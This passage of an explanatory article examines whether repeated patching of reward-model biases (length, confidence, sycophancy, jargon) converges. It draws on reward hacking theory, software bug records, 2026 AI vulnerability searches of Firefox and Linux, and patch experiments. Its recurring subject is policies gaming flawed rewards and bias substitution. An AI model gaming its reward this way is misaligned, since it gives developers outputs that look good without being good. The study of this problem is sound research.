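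Ranking accuracy also does not measure the scale of the scores, which matters even if developers always use the same starting policy. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Patches usually change the spread of the scores, and can increase it. In one example with negatively correlated features, removing length raises the root-mean-square score from 1.12 to 1.41, which strengthens optimisation as much as lowering β by about a fifth.

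### What measuring the optimised policies can establish

The second theorem is positive. Let π be the best policy for the original reward and π′ the best policy for the patched one. Developers who measure the true reward and the spurious features under both can always identify the outcome from

- ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R], the change in true reward, and
- Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ], the change in each spurious feature j other than the patched one.

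The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. It requires no assumption about how the patch works, so it also covers patches to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The practical advice is to optimise a policy against the patched reward, by best-of-N or a short training run, and to report changes in true quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies. None of the 30 published methods they survey has enough reported results to establish a clean success.

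The theorem assumes the true reward is known. In practice, a judge has to be used in its place, and Lamparth and colleagues advise choosing one whose criteria are independent of the reward.

The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. If developers track length, confidence and sycophancy, a shift towards jargon will go unnoticed unless it lowers measured quality. They can conclude only that they found no substitution among the features they measured. Averages can also hide changes, for example if half the answers become more confident and the other half less.

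Real measurements also need a tolerance. In the linear model, a patch leaves another spurious feature unchanged only when a correlation is exactly zero, so almost any patch moves the other features slightly. Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the sampling error as zero. To get the 95% margin of error for one feature down to 0.05 standard deviations, developers need about 3,100 answers from each policy. If they track 20 independent features at that confidence level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tracking more features catches more substitutions but makes it harder to recognise a patch that worked without causing any.

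### How accurate a patched reward has to be

Lamparth and colleagues study a single step of the patch loop. Earlier theorists studied how close a reward must be to the true one before it is safe to optimise, which is the point the loop would have to reach.

The strictest answer comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

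J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom fixes this. The reward still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly better.

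The repair fails if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The two-room reward gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true scores are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a set of policies includes all small variations of some policy's probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of the rewards is constant. In a single-step task, this is because average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities. Unless two non-constant linear functions have the same contour lines, some small change to the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score nearly as well as possible doesn't help, because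 that set also includes all small variations of some policy's probabilities.

For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, correcting a detail of the earlier result.

Language models sample words at random, so the negative result is the more relevant one. On the set of all possible policies, a patched reward remains hackable until it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. But hackability is a weak reason for alarm, because a reward counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to encounter them. A robot that fully optimises the two-room reward, for example, still cleans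 two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking.

A patched reward can meet the lower standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, who count a policy as hacking only if it performs worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repair method prevents this kind of hacking. Such a guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement over the base policy.

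Limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, according to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Regret is the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best one available. In the earlier calculation, for example, a rare two-point fault came to dominate the optimised policy's answers even though the average error was only two millionths of a point.

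Developers can limit how far the policy optimises the reward instead of trying to perfect the reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* presents a rule that provably stops optimisation before true reward starts to fall. Lamparth and colleagues note that the rule depends on a bound on the reward's error, which developers would have to obtain by other means.

Rewards can also go wrong by leaving out something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about and a proxy reward that covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so an optimiser takes resources from whatever the proxy omits. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

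Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. Fully optimising the sum of the listed attributes gives these totals:

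| Attributes in the proxy | Total value after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

Each attribute added to the list helps, but only the complete list improves on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that omitting a single attribute can push total value below any level. This holds if that attribute can fall far enough and the states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.

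A bias in a reward counts something irrelevant, which is a different error from omitting something relevant. The two errors can combine when space is limited. For example, a policy rewarded for sounding confident may drop useful caveats to make room for assertions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result for repeated correction is more encouraging. If a person changes the proxy at regular intervals, based on how resources are currently divided, the system can produce value even under adversarial assumptions. No single proxy has to be complete, because later ones can restore what earlier ones neglected. But the person has to notice which attributes are running low, and in a patch loop these may include qualities that the reward model doesn't measure.

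## What software bug records show

Reliability models don't determine how unequal faults are, whether discoveries slow down as code ages, or how many new faults each fix creates, so these have to be measured. Decades of bug records provide estimates. Most come from operating systems and browsers, where old code stays in use for many years, and many cover only vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit.

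### Frequent and rare faults

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the faults that customers had encountered in nine of the company's large software products. He estimated that a single installation would run into about a third of these faults only once each in about 5,000 years of use. Around 2% would each appear at least once every five years. In a typical product, this 2% accounts for about two-thirds of expected failures, while the rarest four-fifths of faults account for about 6%.

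Adams asked whether IBM should send every customer the fixes for faults other customers had met. He concluded that most of the benefit comes from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which turn up early in a product's life. Once the code has had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer does better to wait and fix only the faults that cause it trouble.

Every fix risks introducing a new fault. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years adds an average of 0.0002 failures a year. If its fix has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years, the fix adds an average of 0.002 failures a year, ten times as many as it removes.

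Half of this advice applies to reward models. A patch can do harm, so patching a bias that no policy exploits adds risk for little benefit. But a bias that rarely shows up may still need patching, because optimisation can turn a one-in-a-million answer into most of the policy's output.

### Whether old code runs out of vulnerabilities

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that years of finding and patching vulnerabilities had left fewer to find. He could not rule out that people find them in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If the supply barely shrinks, announcing each new vulnerability may help attackers more than removing it helps users.

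A year later, Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They followed it through 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated the vulnerabilities present at the start from those added later. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported the older vulnerabilities fell. The fall was slow, though, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

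Part of the disagreement is statistical. Failing to rule out a constant rate is weak evidence that the rate is constant, because small samples can hide large declines. If a program has 18 reported vulnerabilities in the first half of a study and 12 in the second, chance could easily explain the difference. A fall from 90 to 60 is proportionally the same but much harder to explain by chance.

The two studies also covered different code. Reports for a whole product include faults in both old and recently added code, so the total can stay level while the old code improves. Ozment and Schechter tested for a decline in the old code alone. That code made up 61% of the lines in the final version, and 62% of all reported vulnerabilities had been present since the start of the study. Old code therefore had about as many reported vulnerabilities per line as newer code, although people had less time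 to search the newer code.

Later work fits this explanation. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The decline tends to disappear when researchers count bugs across whole projects. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, in XRDS, describes a comparison of many projects that found no overall rise or fall in security bugs, although individual projects showed strong upward or downward trends.

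Fewer reports can also mean fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 66 for the Apache web server, and 21 for the related Tomcat server. They expected fixes to become rarer as the easy ones ran out, but their data did not support this. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

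The encryption library OpenSSL is an extreme case. The discovery of the Heartbleed vulnerability in 2014 drew great attention to it. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 developers had tripled their monthly code changes, made the code much less complex, and found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by its vulnerability count, OpenSSL would have seemed to be getting worse.

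Discovery can also start slowly. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured the time from a program's release to its first four vulnerabilities. They describe a "honeymoon" in which the first takes longer to appear than the later ones, because attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code. The simplest reliability models instead predict that discovery is fastest at the beginning. Discovery of a reward model's biases may also start slowly if the policy has not trained long enough to reach them.

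The decline in OpenBSD depended on code that stayed the same. A reward model that developers retrain every round has no such unchanged part, but the old preference data carries over, along with any biases it contains.

### Fixes that fail or create new faults

The patch loop can finish only if each fix creates fewer than one new fault on average. Published estimates for ordinary software are well below that limit. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who estimates that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs.

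Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, found higher rates of incorrect fixes in operating systems. They sampled fixes for bugs that had appeared after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system maintained for 12 years. Depending on the system, 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the source files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

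Security fixes in open-source projects are somewhat more reliable. About 7% of them don't completely remove the vulnerability, and nearly 5% harm the program in some other way.

"Incorrect" covers fixes that leave the old fault in place as well as those that add a new one. For the amount of work remaining, the two are equivalent, since either way one fault is left to repair. With p as the share of incorrect fixes, clearing 100 faults takes 100/(1 − p) fixes on average:

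| Kind of fix | Incorrect | Fixes needed to clear 100 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Typical repair | 7% | 108 |
| Poorly structured program | 20% | 125 |
| Operating system, lowest rate | 14.8% | 117 |
| Operating system, highest rate | 24.4% | 132 |
| Concurrency bug | 39% | 164 |

Bad fixes therefore prolong debugging but don't make it endless. These figures count only the errors that somebody noticed, but even at the highest overall rate for operating systems, the true number of faults per fix would have to be about four times the observed number to reach one.

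Some parts of a program can still be harder to fix than the average suggests. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examined cases in which fixing one regression (something that used to work and then broke) introduced another. If every fix had an independent 20% chance of doing this, only one fix in 125 would lead to a chain of three more bugs. But the chances are probably not independent, because the second fix often has to change the same code that made the first one go wrong.

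The margin may not apply to reward models, because a typical software fix changes only a few lines, whereas retraining can change the score of every answer.

### What old tests can catch

Programmers guard against bad fixes with a regression suite, which they build largely from inputs that triggered past faults. If the suite passes, the program still handles those inputs correctly. This is useful because a later change can easily undo a fix.

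A passing test suite gives much less evidence about faults that nobody has found than about known ones. Developers added most of the tests because the program once failed them, then repaired the program until it passed, so the tests are a poor sample of possible inputs. Passing even 10,000 such tests therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate the way passing on 10,000 random inputs would.

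The tester Boris Beizer called a related effect the pesticide paradox. A test method leaves behind the bugs it doesn't detect, just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it doesn't kill. The more thoroughly developers apply one method, the less they learn about the remaining bugs by applying it again.

Mozilla has long used fuzzers to look for faults in Firefox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), for example, describes a bug in the code for web tables that they missed for years. A table cell can be set to extend over all the remaining rows. The browser stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a value above 65,535, and a limit normally prevented larger values. But if a page used this setting and then added more than 65,535 rows, it bypassed the limit and the field overflowed.

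The test case that triggers this bug is extremely small, but a fuzzer is unlikely to produce it by chance because the test must combine one particular setting with an enormous number of rows. Someone who reads the code and asks what happens at the limit can find the bug directly.

Reward benchmarks have the same limitation. A benchmark that tests for length, flattery and formatting biases will show whether those biases have returned, but developers who keep patching until the scores are perfect will know little more about other biases than when they started.

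### The cost of the next bug

Running the same search on more computers is the most obvious way to find more bugs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested how far this helps by running two widely used fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. They found that discovering new bugs takes much more computing power than rediscovering known ones.

A fuzzer finds the same set of bugs in half the time with twice as many machines. On one collection of programs, a single machine took just under six hours to produce crashes in 166 fuzzing runs, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. But finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. If each further bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten more bugs require about 1,000 times as many, and twenty more about a million times.

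Failure rates that vary widely produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of 60 faults, each tenfold increase in testing found ten more faults.

For vulnerabilities in a standard set of 25 programs, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. But each program contained an already known vulnerability, so the experiment measured how long a fuzzer takes to rediscover known bugs. Böhme and Falk also simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times, and assumed that machines share discoveries instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so more machines would be needed in practice.

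Some programs fell short of the rule. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The text-processing library libxml2 departed from the rule in the other direction. Its curve followed one straight line and then turned upwards onto a steeper one. A three-month run confirmed the change, which a tester who stopped during the first phase would not have expected.

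In the patch loop, this means rechecking old biases takes much less effort than finding new ones. A team that puts the same effort into searching every round should expect to find fewer new biases each time, even if many remain.

### AI searches of heavily tested code

In 2026, developers began to search old programs for bugs with language models, which work very differently from earlier tools. They can read source code, form a hypothesis about a bug, write a test case and run it. The results are the best available evidence of how many bugs earlier methods had missed.

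In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* attributes 271 of these to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, all fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases the ratings on the type of crash, and its engineers generally don't build a working attack to confirm them. Most single bugs also wouldn't let an attacker take over the browser, because it has several layers of protection.

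One of the published bugs, in the code for a common label on web forms, was 15 years old, and another, in a language for transforming documents, was 20. A third was in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. If vulnerabilities in Firefox had the 2.6-year median lifetime from the OpenBSD study and were all equally easy to find, about one in 200 would survive for 20 years.

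OpenAI has since reported a similar search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one run, according to *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI's system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

OpenAI also searched Firefox for flaws, after Mozilla's large clean-up in the spring. Its new GPT-6 Cyber model helped find 81 previously unknown flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that all 81 were high-severity and that the model showed another 30 known problems to be more serious than Mozilla had thought.

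| Program searched | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, before version 148 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 security bugs |
| Firefox, before version 150 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 security bugs, 180 of high severity |
| Firefox, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 new bugs of high severity |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 working exploits |
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 working exploits |

The two Linux results are the easiest to compare, because InternetUA says OpenAI ran both models with the same surrounding software. The newer model produced almost six times as many exploits. Part of the difference may come from skill at building attacks, since producing an exploit takes more than finding the bug. The Firefox counts are harder to compare, because the searches differed in effort and Mozilla fixed many bugs between them.

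### An exhausted search or an emptied stock

These records support two readings. One is that a flat discovery curve only ever means that a particular search method has found all the faults it can. The other is that a program contains a finite number of faults, and a strong enough searcher can find them all.

For the period before 2026, the first reading fits much better. Firefox had a steady 20 to 30 fixes a month, and its record up to 2020 showed that it was improving with age. Yet it still contained hundreds of serious bugs that a searcher able to read code could find.

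Mozilla nevertheless argues for the second reading. "The defects are finite," its post concludes, and developers will at last be able to find them all. Its reasons include that the new model could find every category of vulnerability that human experts can find, and that it found nothing an excellent human researcher could not have found. Mozilla also doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of bug, because Firefox is modular and people can reason about one part at a time.

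This is a reasonable argument that the kinds of bug are limited, but it is weaker as an estimate of how many bugs are left, because comparing the model with human experts cannot reveal bugs that both miss. A few weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet reached the end of Firefox's latent bugs, though it was pleased with the trend.

A simple calculation shows what it would look like for a stock of undiscovered bugs to empty. Suppose developers add 25 security bugs a month and each survives 45 months on average (a median of 2.6 years). The stock then settles at 25 × 45 = 1,125 bugs, and people find 25 a month. Suppose a new searcher then cuts the average lifetime to three months.

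| Month of the new search | Bugs found that month | Bugs left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 827 |
| 3 | 178 | 461 |
| 6 | 81 | 217 |
| 12 | 33 | 94 |

Monthly discoveries jump and then fall back towards their original 25, but the stock of undiscovered bugs settles at 75, one-fifteenth of its former size. Because the monthly counts are the same before and after the search, they don't measure this improvement. In a program that keeps changing, the list of bugs never converges, but reliability can still improve a great deal.

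Firefox's later record neither confirms nor rules out such a decline. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that version 159, released in late October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. That is fewer than in version 150, but many more than in a typical month of 2025. The search may be slowly reducing the number of bugs left to find, or better models may keep finding bugs that earlier ones could not.

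Changes in how Mozilla releases and reports fixes make the trend harder to interpret. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that new versions have appeared more often since September, so each contains fixes from a shorter period. Mozilla also now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, whereas it used to group them. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that advisory counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

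The 81 bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found do not settle the question either. In the calculation above, a search capable of finding every bug would still have 177 left to find after seven months. A better test would give an old and a new model the same frozen version of the program and equal budgets. If several stronger models in a row found almost nothing new, that would be much better evidence that the bugs had run out.

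Some researchers doubt that every vulnerability can be removed, even in principle. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) draws on a result from the theory of computation, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It finds little support for the view that the undiscovered vulnerabilities are few enough to remove. But the result about arbitrary programs does not show that any particular program has endless faults, and Mozilla's argument is about programs that people have deliberately kept understandable.

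Mozilla accepts that this condition could fail. As AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. A learned reward model is too complicated to understand from the start. Nobody designed its weights as separate parts for people to inspect, so the strongest argument that faults are finite and findable does not apply.

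The AI searches also depended on a reliable way to confirm a bug. Mozilla had tried earlier language models on its code, but they raised too many false alarms to be used widely. The searches became practical once a model could run its own test cases, because a memory error produces a definite crash. When a reward model overrates an answer, no crash or similar signal confirms the error.

Mozilla's engineers have also avoided some of the searching. Outside researchers had sent them several attacks that escaped the browser's protective sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. The engineers froze these templates by default instead of repairing each route separately. They later saw in the logs of the AI searches that the model had tried this kind of attack many times and failed.

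## Experiments that patch one named bias or a few

A patch to a reward model can create new faults, but these may not appear until someone trains a policy on the patched scores. Most experiments don't go that far and instead test the patched reward model on fixed pairs of answers, where patches often do well.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues' activation patch needs no retraining. They tested it on five reward models. Three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI were near the top of public rankings, and the fifth was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

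1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question that differ in one feature, such as a concise correct solution and a padded version of it.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record h, the list of activations from which the last step computes the score.
3. Average h over the answers with the feature and over those without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one. The result, p, is the feature's direction.
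4. For every new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p. At full strength (α = 1), nothing along p remains.
5. Compute the score from the edited activations.

The last step is usually a weighted sum w·h, so the patch changes each score by −α(p·h)(w·p). Long answers lose points if the reward model overrates length (w·p is positive) and gain points if it underrates length (w·p is negative). Developers therefore don't need to know in advance which way the model errs.

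Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school maths problems from GSM8K, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether it is concise or padded. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models did the opposite and picked correct answers less often when they were padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. The bias that Fein and colleagues had to patch in these models therefore seems to have come from an earlier patch.

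The patch narrowed the gap for both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on concise answers. It also worked on other text. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

The patch also worked for expressions of uncertainty. Before the patch, all five models preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the patch, the models preferred plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong, as one would want. A preference for options in particular positions shrank significantly in three of the five models.

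These gains came with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy was 70.1% without a patch and 69.3% with the length patch. It was also 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty patches combined, so adding the other two lowered it no further. However, the formal test was lenient, because it only ruled out a loss of more than five points, which is about the spread across the top five models on the leaderboard.

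### Biases that resist the patch

Removing a direction did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer to each one. The unpatched models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. The patch could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

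The formula suggests why. The patch lowers every answer's score in proportion to p·h, so it can help only if p·h separates bad agreement from good agreement. But the reward models seem to represent the two in much the same way.

Another bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant is a preference for text that resembles the writing of particular language models. They measured how likely a language model was to produce each answer, relative to a panel of other models. This relative likelihood correlated only weakly with the reward on average, at about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with some language models.

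Even when the patch reduces a bias, the strength that works best differs between models. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence label highest on questions it gets right and the low-confidence label highest on those it gets wrong. The table gives the correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model was right.

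| Reward model | No patch | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

At full strength, the patch roughly doubles calibration in the two Qwen models and cuts it by more than half in the two Llama models. The drop is overcorrection, because the direction carries useful information about confidence as well as the bias. Developers would have to use questions with known answers to find the right strength for each reward model.

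### Training against several biases at once

The best results for patching come from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who compared their patched reward models with human preferences. They took ordinary training pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had a language model rewrite the worse answer to add it. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias taught four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to prefer the unchanged answer.

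The test used 100 new pairs for each bias, with three people judging each pair. The table gives the change in percentage points after patching each bias separately, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column.

| Bias patched | How often the model prefers the biased answer | How often the model disagrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
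| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The clear improvements were for vagueness and jargon, where the models had differed most from people. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen slightly. The unpatched models already favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less, so these patches had no excess to correct.

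Bharadwaj and colleagues then patched length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. The share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the padded answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the share fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. For vagueness, it fell from about 61% to 38.5%. The combined patch reduced disagreement with people nearly as much as separate patches did, and slightly more for length, so the three patches did not undo one another. It lowered performance on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by about 0.9%.

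This is good evidence that developers can remove several biases from a reward model at low cost. It is weaker evidence that the patched models can tell when a feature such as length or jargon is warranted. If a model's choices on these pairs were unrelated to people's, preferring the biased answer less often would by itself cut disagreement by about 5 points for length and 15 for jargon. The measured reductions, 3.4 and 17.0 points, are close to that. The added training pairs may explain this, because they show the feature only in the losing answer and so teach the model to penalize it everywhere.

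Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so their experiment cannot show whether optimisation would find another bias.

### Newer patches from 2026

Several methods from 2026 patch reward models with less effort or more precision. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights w of the final scoring step. It uses pairs of a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and structure, and keeps only the pairs that fool the reward model. For each kind of flaw, it averages the difference in activations across these pairs and removes the resulting direction from w. When the score is a weighted sum, removing a direction from w has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activations, so the method differs from that of Fein and colleagues mainly in how it chooses directions.

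Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on their own benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, many of them about law and compliance. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by more than 20 points on average, while fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by about 7. On other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points.

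Liu and colleagues also tested the edited models on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the wrong answer has the more attractive length or formatting. Average accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, but accuracy on some subjects fell. In one model, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat and from 26% to 47% on code, but fell from 36% to 29% on maths. RM-Bench was not a fully independent test, because they took its scores into account when choosing the strength of each edit.

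In another test, they split each flaw's direction into a part shared with general style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, and by 15 points in one model. Removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, while removing the original direction raised it by 16.7. The direction that fools a reward model may therefore be a mixture, and patching its nameable parts one at a time can be much less effective than removing the whole direction.

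*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method compares 500 pairs of texts, identical except that one has Markdown, to find features that respond strongly and consistently to the markup. It then sets the top ten to zero and translates the result back into activations. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most of the formatting features were in the early layers, before the network combines form with meaning, which may be why this bias is easier to isolate than sycophancy.

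| Patch | What developers need beforehand | What the tests measured | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removal (Fein and colleagues) | Pairs that differ in one named feature | Bias tests, RewardBench 2, best-of-64 selection | No |
| Added training pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | A named bias and a model that can write it into answers | Agreement with people, RewardBench | No |
| HARVE (Liu and colleagues) | Good and flawed answers for each kind of flaw | Own benchmark, RM-Bench | No |
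| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | Paired answers and a sparse autoencoder that fits the network | RM-Bench | Not among its research questions |

BiasReducer, another method from 2026, also starts from a fixed list, which has seven attributes. These methods make step 3 of the patch loop, the patch itself, easier, but somebody still has to find and name the bias, or at least collect examples of it.

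### What a length penalty did to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies to see what happens after a patch. They started from a small instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B, and used one of the Skywork reward models. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens and trained four policies for 600 steps at each setting.

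They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
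| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at the stronger setting the policies became less accurate and more confident. Their stated confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

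Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful bias substitution. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Hedges also make answers longer, so a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping them.

That explanation is plausible but not established. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of the growth came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell, or that the policy's confidence raised its reward. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Under the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

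The reward model also had little length bias to remove. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, whereas in Singhal and colleagues' question-answering experiment it more than doubled their length. Fein and colleagues also found that the reward model gave lower scores to correct answers on maths problems when they were padded. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an unnecessary patch can do harm, but weaker evidence about patches for severe biases.

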